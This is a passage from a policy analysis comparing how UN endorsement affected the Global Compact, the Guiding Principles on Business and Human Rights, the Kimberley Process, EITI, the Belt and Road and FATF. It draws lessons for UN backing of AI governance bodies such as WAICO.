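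Donors that ignored the common standard passed much of the burden to others. A donor that keeps its own reporting format avoids the trouble of changing, but a health ministry with few trained staff then has another set of forms to fill in. The burden was much heavier in the pandemic. Dodson, writing for the UN Foundation, which had supported ACT-A, cites an estimate that fully equal access to vaccines could have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. That estimate is inexact because it depends on how many doses poor countries could have used.

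In AI, a large company could probably afford one test in London and another in Shanghai. A government without a testing institute would have more trouble, because it would have nobody of its own to ask if the two tests gave conflicting results on a model's safety.

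## What does business-conduct governance show?

A company can join the UN Global Compact with only a letter from its chief executive, whereas WHO sends inspectors to a factory before it puts a medicine on its list. Secretary-General Kofi Annan announced the Compact at the World Economic Forum in 1999 and launched it in July 2000. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a text that any government or organisation could copy. Unlike the Compact, it had no membership for companies to join.

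The political scientist John Ruggie was the main thinker behind the Compact and also wrote the Guiding Principles, so the two efforts are easier to compare than most. But they differed in when they began, how much governments wanted them and how precise their texts were, and any of these could explain why they turned out differently.

### What Global Compact members promise

The Compact's ten principles cover human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and are based on UN texts such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The principles are broad. The first, for example, is that businesses should support and respect internationally recognised human rights.

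Members of the UN Global Compact have to report on their progress every year. *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) explains that the Compact doesn't verify these reports and relies on activists and the public to spot bad ones. As of March 2024, a report consisted of a statement of support from the company's top executive and either an online questionnaire or a sustainability report, according to the Compact's *Integrity Measures Note*.

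The founders chose this design deliberately. Ruggie described the core of the Compact as a learning forum, where companies would compare what they had done and good practice would drive out bad. Georg Kell, who ran it, said in 2010 that he had kept the entry requirements low so that companies with serious problems could join and improve.

The Compact removes members in large numbers. It first did so in January 2008, when it delisted 394 companies, according to CSRwire. By October 2009 the total had passed 1,000. It expelled another 657 companies in 2014, although 729 joined in the second half of that year alone, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*. The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* list had 20,671 names by 2026.

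The Compact has delisted far more participants than the five investors that PRI delisted, but mainly for failing to submit a report. An earlier version of its list, which covered only that offence, already had 16,095 names. A company that polluted a river but reported on time was therefore less likely to be removed than a well-behaved company that forgot to report. The Compact also accepts complaints about "systematic and egregious abuses", but Berliner and Prakash note that its website doesn't show any complaints or their results.

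The rules on the logo are stricter. The UN Global Compact forbids members to use its name or logo in a way that suggests it has approved their activities or products, and they lose permission to use the logo if it delists them. From January 2014, companies also had to have donated to the Compact's foundation in the previous twelve months to use the logo, according to the Global Compact Network's *UNGC logo policy update to take effect 1 January 2014*.

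Few customers who see a UN logo on a company's website are likely to know these rules. Some business buyers have also treated membership as useful information. Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013) describe companies that relied on suppliers in such schemes to help manage working conditions and environmental risks. Critics called the problem "bluewash" almost from the start. Rampton, writing for the watchdog site PR Watch, quotes the *New York Times* on how it let corporations wrap themselves in the UN flag "without requiring them to do anything new".

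### Did members behave better?

Berliner and Prakash tested this on 2,950 publicly traded American companies, most of them large, from 2000 to 2010. Only 42 had joined the Compact by the end of 2009. The data came from KLD, a firm that rated companies for investors. KLD recorded whether each company had certain "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and certain "concerns", such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions or recent scandals over labour in the supply chain.

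Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as cheap for companies to earn and concerns as expensive to fix. For example, a company could earn the clean-energy strength partly by acknowledging that climate change affected its operations. An earlier study supports this reading. It found that KLD's environmental concerns tracked actual pollution and regulatory violations, while its strengths didn't.

Berliner and Prakash compared the change in each member's ratings after it joined with the change at other companies over the same years. Comparing members with non-members in a single year would have been misleading, because companies choose whether to join. The study didn't count a company as a member in the year it joined, and it adjusted for sales and profits.

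Members gained about 1.1 strengths relative to non-members, but also about half a concern. The table gives results from several versions of the test on a standardised scale, where a positive number under "concerns" means that members got worse.

| Version of the test | Change in strengths | Change in concerns |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,950 companies | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| Each member matched with five non-members of similar size and profits | +0.96 | +0.49 |
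| The same, with matches from the same sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |
| Membership predicted from how many other companies in the sector had joined | +5.08 | +3.53 |

Matching makes the comparison fairer and cuts the rise in concerns by roughly a third to a half. The last row is meant to isolate companies that joined because their peers did. Its estimates are several times larger than the others, which is a reason to distrust them. If a scandal hits a whole sector, more of its companies may join the Compact and more of them will also pick up concerns, so this method could attribute the scandal's effects to the Compact. In a further version that counted the ratings directly, members still had a weakly significant rise in concerns and no significant gain in strengths.

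Membership may also have attracted scrutiny, because a company that advertises its support for human rights is a good target for campaigners, and KLD's analysts may have looked at it more closely. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found that members got more scrutiny of their strengths but not of their concerns. However, the test couldn't control for everything specific to each company, and 42 members is a small group.

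The study is good evidence that joining the Compact didn't improve members' conduct on the things that were expensive to change, but weaker evidence that joining made them worse. It covers only American listed companies, while a large share of the Compact's members are small firms in other countries, which may have had more to learn.

Other researchers found some benefits. Berliner and Prakash review a 2010 study of the world's 2,000 largest companies, in which members were more likely to have internal human rights policies and to appear on a list of the most sustainable corporations. Another study, of the world's 20 largest car and utility companies, found that members were more likely to report in the GRI's format. A third, of the top 100 companies on the Johannesburg stock exchange, found that membership had no effect on human rights procedures.

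These studies compared companies that had chosen to join with companies that hadn't, so the members may well have had better policies already. Selection can also favor companies with worse records. In the American data, future members had more strengths than other companies before they joined, but also more concerns, which fits the adverse selection expected when a seal has no conditions. One can't tell from a single snapshot which kind of selection is stronger. The positive findings also concern policies and reporting formats, the kind of easy step that Berliner and Prakash found members taking. Companies did seem to learn from the Compact, but mostly about how to write policies.

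The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful comparison because its rules changed. At first, no outsiders checked whether companies kept their promises, and participants did little for the environment that they wouldn't have done anyway. After the programme introduced outside monitoring in 2005, participants began to pollute less than non-participants, according to a study that Berliner and Prakash cite. Berliner and Prakash still see the UN Global Compact as a possible foundation for something stronger, and note that it had begun to shorten its reporting deadlines and expel more members.

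### Endorsing a text

Before Ruggie started on the Guiding Principles, the UN had twice failed to agree on rules for multinational companies. Governments began negotiating a code of conduct in the mid-1970s and gave up a decade later. Independent UN experts then drafted a set of Norms, meant to become binding, that would have given companies nearly the same human rights duties as states. Business strongly opposed the Norms, and the Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments, rejected them.

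But companies were facing lawsuits and campaigns, and enough governments wanted to keep working on the subject. In 2005 the Commission asked Annan to appoint a special representative, and he chose Ruggie. The post came with no pay, no authority and at first no budget or staff, as Ruggie (2014) recalls in *Global Governance and “New Governance Theory”*. His work went through three stages, and governments had to approve each one:

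1. From 2005 to 2007 he collected existing standards and clarified disputed terms, such as when a company is complicit in someone else's abuse.
2. In 2008 he proposed a framework with three parts. States must protect people from abuses by companies, companies must respect human rights, and victims need a way to get a remedy. The Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission, unanimously welcomed it.
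3. From 2008 to 2011 he turned the framework into 31 principles with commentary.

Ruggie held nearly fifty consultations on five continents. Ten companies tested his proposals for checking their own conduct, and others tested complaint procedures in five countries. The Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the resulting UN Guiding Principles on 16 June 2011. It was the first time the Council or its predecessor, the Commission, had endorsed a normative text that governments hadn't negotiated themselves. The principles create no new legal obligations, as Ruggie (2017) stresses in *The Social Construction of the UN Guiding Principles*.

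Human rights due diligence is the part that others have copied most. A company looks for harm it may be causing or contributing to, acts to prevent it, tracks whether the action worked and tells the public. Suppose a clothing brand finds that its tight deadlines push a supplier into forced overtime. It would allow more time for orders, check the supplier's overtime records a few months later and publish what it found.

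Ruggie began approaching other standard-setters as soon as the Council had welcomed his framework in 2008, because he didn't expect them to follow the UN automatically. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting a guide to social responsibility, and parts of the draft tied a company's duties to its "sphere of influence", a phrase he thought was inconsistent with his framework. In a November 2009 note, Ruggie (2009) told the drafters he had "serious concerns" and urged them to review every use of the phrase. He later described the human rights chapter in the finished guide as closely shaped by his work.

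The table shows the main adopters. The dates matter for working out what the UN's endorsement contributed.

| When | Who | What they adopted | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | US Congress | Due diligence on minerals from the war zone in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Reporting duties for US-listed companies |
| November 2010 | ISO | A human rights chapter in ISO 26000, its guide to social responsibility | Little beyond consultants who help companies follow the guide |
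| May 2011 | OECD | A human rights chapter, almost word for word | Complaint offices in the 42 countries that had signed up by 2014 |
| January 2012 | International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies | Core concepts, in the standards its clients must meet | Access to loans, including from private banks that follow the same standards |
| May 2024 | European Union | A legal duty of due diligence for large companies | National regulators |

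None of these bodies needed the UN's permission or money. Each already had its own leverage over companies, and the private banks in the fourth row accounted for more than three-quarters of the world's project finance. Ruggie thought "orchestration" might be too strong a word for what he had done, since some of the successes were lucky and others only partial. He is also the main source on what he achieved, though the similarity of the texts is easy to check.

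### Similar texts, uneven conduct

Fifteen years after the endorsement, few large companies do what the shared texts ask. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies, assessed 2,000 of the world's most influential ones and published the results in January 2026. Its *Social Benchmark* found that only one in ten identified and assessed human rights risks in their supply chains. The figure was 14% in high-risk sectors such as clothing and food. Only 13% involved affected people in identifying or assessing risks, and 4% involved them in deciding what to do.

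Companies under closer watch do better. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* covers around 100 companies in high-risk sectors, and 80% of them had improved since their previous assessment. The share whose boards reviewed their human rights strategy rose from 47% to 75%. But while 87% wrote human rights into their supplier contracts, only 39% committed to responsible purchasing practices of their own. In the clothing brand example, most companies would tell the supplier to stop the forced overtime without promising to change the deadlines that caused it.

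These scores depend on what companies disclose, and the Alliance reads only disclosures in English. A company can improve its score by publishing more, and the 100 or so companies it assesses repeatedly have had time to learn what it looks for. The scores therefore reflect companies' procedures more than workers' lives. *How Will Human Rights Due Diligence Laws Change Company Practice?* (Howitt, 2026) reports that speakers at the UN's yearly forum on the principles in November 2026 praised companies for adopting a common language but questioned whether outcomes for workers and communities had improved.

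Binding law may improve companies' conduct. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Social Benchmark 2024 Insights Report* (2024) found that companies based in countries with human rights regulations scored nearly 60% higher on average. The laws may not explain the whole gap, since countries that pass them probably had more careful companies to begin with. But the gap is consistent with Responsible Care, where conduct improved after someone started checking it.

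AI companies have the same gap between principles and practice. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2026 Benchmark Hub* (2026), 38% of major technology companies publish ethical principles for AI, but none disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments.

### The EU weakens its law

The European Union went furthest in turning the Guiding Principles into an obligation. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive passed into law on 24 May 2024, after two years of negotiation. On 26 February 2025, the European Commission proposed to cut it back, and a deal followed that December, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026).

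In changes that took effect in March 2026, the European Union raised the directive's thresholds for EU companies from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. It capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover, dropped the requirement for climate transition plans and postponed the start to July 2029. It also limited how far member states' own general due diligence laws can go beyond the directive, so the common standard now partly works as a ceiling.

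The EU also removed its common rules on civil liability, which would have let victims sue companies on a similar basis in every member state. In *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, Rühl (2026) argues that governments should introduce such liability anyway.

The EU's official reason for weakening its due diligence directive was competitiveness. Foreign pressure added to the push for cuts but can't have started it. *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026) describes a trade deal with the United States that commits the EU to ensuring the directive doesn't unduly restrict transatlantic trade, and new Chinese rules that limit the supply-chain information companies need to comply. But the Commission had proposed its cuts months before the American deal. American business groups still call the weakened directive a threat to US sovereignty in their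 *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published.

Even so, speakers at the November forum thought the directive's definition of due diligence and its four stages matched the Guiding Principles almost exactly. The EU kept the UN's text and reduced the number of companies that have to follow it. Other governments, including the United Kingdom, Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand, are still moving towards such laws.

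### Approving a participant or approving a standard

The most likely explanation for the difference between the two efforts is that the UN approved participants in the Compact but a standard in the Guiding Principles. A company gets most of the Compact's benefit when it joins, and the UN then has to monitor thousands of members or accept that some will embarrass it. Under the Guiding Principles, no company could claim UN approval by signing anything, and the job of applying the text went to bodies that already had regulators, lenders or complaint offices.

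This comparison is a little unfair to the Compact, because researchers judged it by how its members behaved, while the Guiding Principles owe their reputation mainly to how many organisations copied them. The evidence that the principles improved company conduct is also thin. But they did lead rival standard-setters to agree on what a responsible company should do, which the Compact did not, and that agreement is closer to what the UN wants from AI initiatives.

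Approving participants can also work, as WHO's prequalification did for individual products. The UN could in theory have inspected Compact members in the same way, but it would have needed inspectors for thousands of companies across every industry. Approving schemes run by governments, such as the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds, adds another difficulty because the governments being checked also vote at the UN.

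Timing accounts for part of the principles' success. Three of the five adopters in the table acted before the Council endorsed the principles in June 2011, so that endorsement can't have persuaded them. The Council's welcome of the framework in 2008 could have, because it gave Ruggie a mandate to take to the OECD and ISO while they were rewriting their own texts. If he had finished five years later, those texts might have been closed to revision. The 2008 approval of unfinished work probably mattered most, and it was useful mainly because Ruggie spent the next three years acting on it.

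Demand from governments matters at least as much. Other bodies could have copied the Norms too, but governments didn't want them, and the Norms failed. Governments found the Guiding Principles easier to accept because they added no legal duties. In 2014 the Council set up a working group to write a binding treaty on the same subject, and the UN Human Rights Council's *Report on the tenth session of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2024) shows that negotiations were still under way ten years later. Unanimous support for a voluntary text didn't extend to a binding one, and the EU's retreat suggests that even governments that have passed a binding law may reconsider it.

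The precision of the text also helped. An official drafting a law can do little with a request to respect human rights, but can copy a four-step procedure. Precision wasn't enough by itself, since the Norms spelled out companies' duties in treaty-like language and still failed. The principles are precise about process but much less so about results. A company has to look for harm and act on what it finds, but the text sets no limit on injuries or unpaid wages beyond which the company has failed. The lack of a limit probably made the standard easier for everyone to adopt, but it also let companies comply on paper without changing much.

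The Guiding Principles had a good text, willing governments and lucky timing all at once, and there are too few cases to separate these causes neatly. The distinction between approving participants and approving standards still matters for AI, because Guterres's praise for WAICO approved a participant, and required less of it than the Compact requires of its members. If the UN instead approved a procedure for testing models, WAICO and the International Network could both adopt it without recognising each other. But if the procedure covered only how to test a model, and not which results should stop its release, it could spread as widely as due diligence has and leave companies as free as before.

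## What happened when the UN backed initiatives run by states?

The Global Compact could remove thousands of companies without a dispute in the General Assembly because companies have no vote there. Governments vote there, so evidence about companies, cities and charities may understate how hard it is for the UN to deal with states.

UN bodies have backed four government-run initiatives that are closer to the AI case. The Kimberley Process certifies that rough diamonds haven't financed rebel wars. In the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), governments and companies disclose payments for oil, gas and minerals. The Belt and Road Initiative is China's programme of lending and building abroad. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes rules against money laundering.

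### Diamonds and the consensus rule

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone sold diamonds to pay for their wars. The Security Council banned the trade in those stones, but a buyer in Antwerp couldn't tell them from any others. African diamond-producing countries met in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000 to look for a solution, and that December the General Assembly called for an international certification scheme. The scheme began operating in January 2003, and the Security Council declared its strong support the same month.

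The scheme works like this:

1. Each member government sets up controls that track rough diamonds from the mine to the border.
2. It seals every export in a tamper-resistant container and issues a certificate that the stones are free of conflict.
3. The importing government checks the certificate.
4. Members trade rough diamonds only with other members and share their production and trade figures.

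The trading rule makes membership valuable because a country outside the scheme loses almost every legal buyer. In 2004 members removed the Republic of the Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for, and readmitted it three years later. In 2013 they suspended the Central African Republic after rebels overthrew its government.

The diamond industry says that conflict diamonds fell from as much as 15% of world trade to under 1%. Peace probably explains much of this, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, before the first certificate was issued. The figure also depends on the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds. As Diamond World's *Kimberley Process edges closer to expanding definition of conflict diamonds* points out, the definition covers only stones that rebel groups use to fund war against legitimate governments and leaves out abuses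 by states. The founders tied this wording to the UN's own resolutions. It suited the problem they had in 2000 and let governments join without bringing their own conduct under the scheme.

In late 2008 Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields from small-scale miners, and Human Rights Watch estimated that soldiers killed more than 200 people. A Kimberley Process review team visited in 2009 and recommended suspending Zimbabwe. But members decide by consensus, and neighbouring governments defended Zimbabwe, so the members agreed on a work plan and a monitor instead. In November 2011 they let exports from Marange resume. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped to expose the trade in conflict diamonds and create the scheme, left a month later.

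The inspection team got into the country, found abuses and proposed a penalty, but the governments responsible for imposing it couldn't agree.

Attempts to widen the definition have failed for the same reason. Krawitz, in *How to define conflict diamonds?*, blames the need for unanimity for more than a decade of stalled reform. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the gap more embarrassing, since Russia is one of the largest diamond producers and the definition covers rebel groups but not governments. In November 2025, delegates from 86 countries met in Dubai and failed to agree on a wider definition for a third straight year, after a small group of participants blocked it, according to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform*. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) reports that they also couldn't choose a chair for 2026.

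Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 86 countries has a 3% chance of objecting to a reform and decides independently. The chance that nobody objects is 0.97 to the power of 86, or about 7%. Under a two-thirds majority rule, the same reform would almost certainly pass.

The General Assembly kept adopting resolutions in support of the scheme. When it adopted one of them, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) complained in its *EU Statement* that the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds was still very narrow. The Assembly could in theory make its support depend on a wider definition, but it has usually adopted its diamond resolutions without a vote, and the governments that block reform in the Kimberley Process are also members of the Assembly.

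### Publishing what governments earn

British Prime Minister Tony Blair announced the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) in 2002. In each member country, companies report what they paid the government, the government reports what it received, and an independent administrator compares the two. If a company reports paying $50 million and the ministry reports receiving $44 million, somebody has to publicly explain the $6 million difference. A committee of officials, company representatives and campaigners oversees the work.

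In February 2008, 17 governments, including Britain, Norway and Azerbaijan, proposed a draft General Assembly resolution, *Strengthened transparency in the extractive industries* (2008). The version the Assembly adopted that September, *Strengthening transparency in industries* (2008), dropped "extractive" from the title. It "notes the efforts" of countries in voluntary initiatives, including EITI, and sets no conditions for EITI or its members. EITI still told its readers that the resolution gave it "strong backing", which suggests that even a weak endorsement can be of some use to an initiative's sponsors.

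EITI did become stricter, but its own members made the change. In 2013 it adopted a tougher standard, though some campaigners thought it didn't go far enough, according to IPS's *Advocates Cheer Tightening of Extractives Transparency Standards* (2013). One of them, a director of Global Witness, sat on EITI's board, where campaigners, companies and governments all have seats. Global Witness had walked out of the Kimberley Process less than 18 months earlier.

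Countries also have to pass a review called validation. Outside firms carried out these reviews at first, and EITI's secretariat later took over much of the work. The board then decides whether a country is in good standing. In 2009 Azerbaijan, one of the sponsors of the draft resolution, became the first country to pass. Its government later cracked down on independent campaign groups, whose participation EITI requires. The board downgraded Azerbaijan in 2015 and suspended it in March 2017, and Azerbaijan left within days. Later that year the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development still approved a $500 million loan for a pipeline to carry Azerbaijani gas. The United States also quit in 2017, before validators had assessed it.

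So a government can't easily block a finding in EITI, but it can leave, and leaving may not cost it much.

Researchers disagree about whether membership reduces corruption. Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe (2017), in *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*, found that joining gave mineral-rich countries some protection against their general tendency to become more corrupt. Sovacool, Walter and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse*, found that the first 16 countries to pass validation did no better on most measures of governance and development than they had before, or than other countries. Both studies are limited because governments choose whether to join. There is also reason to expect modest effects, because officials can steal when they award a licence or spend the revenue, and comparing what companies report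 paying with what governments report receiving would not reveal either kind of theft.

### The Belt and Road at the UN

Kimberley and EITI both have rules that a member can break. Xi Jinping launched the Belt and Road in 2013 as a Chinese policy, and there is no international standard for which projects belong to it.

China nevertheless worked hard to get the Belt and Road Initiative into UN texts. The Security Council welcomed regional cooperation through efforts such as the Belt and Road when it renewed the mandate of its political mission in Afghanistan in 2016, 2017 and 2018. In March 2019 the United States objected. The Council avoided a deadlock by cutting the text from 45 operative paragraphs to nine and renewing the mission for six months instead of a year (Sievers and Daws 2019, *To avoid Chinese and US vetoes*). It dropped provisions on the peace process, the coming elections and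 women's participation, on which members had largely agreed. The American delegate accused China of having "held the resolution hostage", and China's delegate replied that the Belt and Road had nothing to do with geopolitics. That September, China threatened to veto the next text if it left the initiative out again, but gave way, according to Dawn's *UN Council overcomes Chinese veto threat to renew Afghan mission*.

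China threatened to veto a UN mission over a friendly mention, so it clearly valued UN approval. Under the model of the sponsor's choice, this should have let the UN ask for something in return, but the three resolutions passed without any demand about how China chose or built its projects.

UN agencies did not need a Security Council vote to get involved in the Belt and Road Initiative. The UN Development Programme signed a cooperation agreement with China in September 2016 (UNDP (2016)), and UNEP signed one that December. The heads of 28 UN agencies went to Beijing for the first Belt and Road Forum in May 2017, according to the UN Environment Management Group. There, China promised 60 billion yuan ($8.7 billion) in aid over three years to developing countries and to international organisations taking part in the initiative. It also signed aid agreements with 14 of those organisations (China's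 State Council (2017)).

Some of the money paid for work on the Belt and Road's image. AidData, which tracks Chinese government finance, lists a $3.7 million grant from a UN trust fund to link the initiative with the UN's development goals. In September 2022 the UN published a progress report on those links at an event co-hosted by the head of its economic and social department and China's ambassador (United Nations, *Implementing the 2030 Agenda by enhancing complementarities and synergies*). The report drew partly on information from UN bodies that had carried out Belt and Road projects.

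This doesn't mean the agencies sold their approval, since they take project money from many governments and poor countries do need roads and power lines. But under the model, a sponsor was supposed to earn approval by changing its conduct. China could also offer money, and an agency whose programme depends on a sponsor's grant will find it harder to criticise that sponsor later.

China has taken a similar position on AI. In its 2025 action plan, published alongside the proposal for WAICO, China called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI (Basu 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*).

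### UNEP's green coalition

UNEP came closest to using its involvement to change how China built projects abroad. Its *Green Belt and Road Strategy* acknowledges that critics often pointed to the poor environmental record of Chinese investments abroad. The agency decided that it "should not withhold" support but had to stay impartial, so it planned to seek other donors and work directly with the countries receiving the projects. It wanted Belt and Road investments to meet international norms and the banks behind them to adopt sustainable lending practices. UNEP (2018) published written questions from the United States about the plan.

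UNEP and China's environment ministry set up the Belt and Road Initiative International Green Development Coalition, which opened in April 2019 with 134 partners, including 26 environment ministries. UNEP's *The Belt and Road Initiative International Green Development Coalition* describes a voluntary network for policy dialogue, research and training, and lists no standard that projects had to meet and no way to remove a partner.

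The coalition's most concrete product was its December 2020 guidance. According to the Green Finance & Development Center, a research centre at Fudan University, the guidance sorted projects by their effects on climate, pollution and biodiversity. It rated solar power green and coal red. Hydropower dams were red because they threaten rivers, but a dam could get a better rating if its builder took enough precautions. The guidance recommended that Chinese authorities and banks supervise red projects more closely, but it was not binding.

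Chinese ministries later issued stricter guidelines of their own, but even the 2022 version only "encourages" companies to use international standards, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Green Development Policies*. *Chinese Multilateralism and the Promise of a Green Belt and Road*, from the US think tank CSIS, judged China's green initiatives in general "too voluntary to be effective" and too opaque to assess. They also lacked a good baseline. *Greening the Belt and Road Initiative*, from the French institute IDDRI, points out that nobody had assessed the first five years of projects before the greening began.

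### Coal before and after the pledge

In September 2021, Xi Jinping told the UN General Assembly that China would not build new coal-fired power projects abroad. If UN involvement changed the Belt and Road, one would hope to see the change in coal projects, since coal plants are easier to count than standards.

| When | Chinese-backed coal plants abroad |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Projects worth about $2 billion stall or end |
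| 2019 | Projects worth about $22 billion stall or end |
| 2020 | Projects worth about $25 billion (23 gigawatts) stall or end, and nobody announces a new one |
| First half of 2021 | No coal project gets Belt and Road money |
| September 2021 | Xi makes the pledge |
| 2022–23 | No new coal funding, but 8 gigawatts from older projects start operating |
| July 2025 | Developers have cancelled 59.3 gigawatts since the pledge, and 31.4 gigawatts remain in the pipeline |

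The figures up to 2020 come from the Green Finance & Development Center's *Coal phase-out in the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI)*, and those for early 2021 from a later brief by the same center (2021). Boston University Global Development Policy Center's *No New Coal* covers 2022–23, and *Four years on* (Nesan, Qiu and Wang, 2025) covers the years since the pledge.

Development of new Chinese coal plants abroad had nearly stopped before Xi spoke. Of the 52 projects announced between mid-2014 and the end of 2020, one had gone into operation by then. Lenders were charging more for coal projects, solar power had become much cheaper, and countries such as Bangladesh were losing interest.

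Cancellations also didn't obviously speed up after September 2021. Nesan and colleagues' total of 59.3 gigawatts averages about 15 gigawatts a year, compared with 23 in 2020 alone. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2020 one includes projects that developers had only shelved or left idle.

The shift to clean energy is also less impressive than it looks. Wind and solar made up about 13% of the capacity that Chinese investors and state banks funded from 2000 to 2021 and over 68% in 2022–23. But the total capacity funded had dropped from about 16 gigawatts a year before the pandemic to about 4, and only 3 gigawatts of the capacity funded in 2022–23 was renewable.

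The pledge probably made a difference by stopping coal from coming back. Nesan and colleagues report that Chinese state companies and banks halted their projects almost immediately, but private companies kept building, mostly in Indonesia, "captive" plants that power a single smelter or industrial park off the grid. In July 2025, 12.1 gigawatts were still under construction at 14 sites, most of it captive, and three captive projects had been added to the pre-permit list over the previous year. It is unclear whether the pledge covers such plants. China hasn't put any agency in charge of carrying it out, and the UN has no procedure for asking China what it covers.

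*No more coal abroad!* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2024) used interviews and policy documents to trace China's promise to bargaining with other governments, lobbying by international alliances and pressure from interest groups inside China. The coalition claims some of the credit. According to the Belt and Road Portal's *China to stop new coal abroad for greener BRI*, it gave Chinese authorities a report in February 2021 that "firmly underpinned" their decision. The partners it thanks by name include WWF, ClientEarth and the World Resources Institute, but not UNEP.

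Christoph Nedopil Wang, the founding director of the Green Finance & Development Center, also thinks the coalition mattered, but he considers the change of heart in host countries a very important cause. He belonged to the coalition and was the lead author of its guidance, so he had some reason to rate its influence highly. He adds that China prefers to announce environmental promises at the UN because a promise at a climate summit would look like a concession. If he is right, the UN gave China a place to commit itself without appearing to give in.

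UNEP may have done more than this. Its name could have made it easier for foreign environmental groups to work with a Chinese ministry, which may have needed outside support against the coal industry. But the ministry might have found the same partners without UNEP, and the fall in coal investment came first. The coalition had no conditions set in advance and no outside checks, so it does badly on the questions that distinguish steering from benefit to the sponsor.

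### Lists that banks read

The G7 founded FATF in 1989, and FATF says it drew up its first forty recommendations in 1990. In 2000 it began publishing a list of countries that didn't cooperate. Both the standard and the penalty therefore existed before July 2005, when the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1617* (2005) "strongly" urged all states to apply FATF's standards. The resolution, adopted under Chapter VII, required governments to freeze terrorists' money but only urged them to follow FATF. FATF welcomed the resolution at its October meeting (Agence Europe (2005)), and the Council repeated the appeal in 2019 (FATF).

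Experts from other countries assess a government's laws and how well it enforces them. A government with serious gaps usually has a year to fix them before FATF considers putting it on a public "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. A "black list" covers the worst cases. FATF can't fine anyone, but banks read its lists, and some ask more questions of clients in a listed country, charge them more or turn them away. Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

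The Security Council's appeal probably helped most with governments that had no say in FATF's rules, since FATF had only about thirty member countries in 2005. It's hard to know how much it helped, because those governments already had FATF's list to worry about. The banks' reaction to the list didn't depend on the UN.

FATF is tougher on middle powers than on great powers. It grey-listed Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, although both were members. The United States got a failing grade in 2016 for not knowing who really owned the companies registered there, but its other scores kept it off the grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's appeals.

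### Who can block a finding

| | Who wrote the standard? | Who checks? | Can a powerful sponsor block a finding against itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | Governments, with industry and campaigners, using a UN definition | Visiting teams from other members, industry and campaign groups | Yes, and so can a weak one with a few friends |
| EITI | Its own board of governments, companies and campaigners | Outside validators, later mostly EITI's secretariat | Not easily, but it can leave |
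| Belt and Road | China, with advice from UNEP and others | Nobody with the power to penalise | There is no formal finding to block |
| FATF | Its member governments | Experts from other governments | Sometimes |

How strongly the UN supported these schemes doesn't predict how well they held their sponsors to account. The Kimberley Process couldn't suspend Zimbabwe, even though both the General Assembly and the Security Council backed the scheme. EITI, which had one lukewarm resolution, suspended a government that had sponsored the draft of that resolution.

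Voting rules explain more. When a government is accused, companies and campaigners on EITI's board also have votes. In the Kimberley Process, campaigners can join a review visit but have no say in the final decision. A UN body that endorsed an AI organisation could reasonably ask who votes on a bad test result before asking which test the organisation uses.

It also matters whether a country can avoid judgement by staying outside an initiative. Azerbaijan escaped EITI's judgement by quitting, but a country can't escape FATF's by refusing to join, because FATF lists non-members too. An AI testing body could do the same by publishing results for every important model, whether or not the developer's government had signed up. That would work for models that anyone can download, but testing other models would require access, which the developer or its government could refuse.

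## What has the UN given AI bodies so far, and what did it get in return?

When Guterres praised WAICO in July 2026, no country had ratified its founding agreement. WAICO had no track record, and its sponsor was still looking for members. UN approval is probably worth most to a sponsor at that stage, so this was also the UN's best chance to ask for something in return. In the same month, governments were nominating training centres, at the UN's invitation, for a capacity-building network that the UN supports.

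### From proposal to ratification

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the organisation at a Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xi Jinping took up the idea that November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, and by June 2026 his government was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement was ready for signature less than a year after Li's speech. The Kimberley Process took more than two and a half years to go from a first meeting to a working scheme, but its founders had to agree on export controls and a ban on trade with outsiders. WAICO's founders asked much less of each other, and their organisation isn't operating yet.

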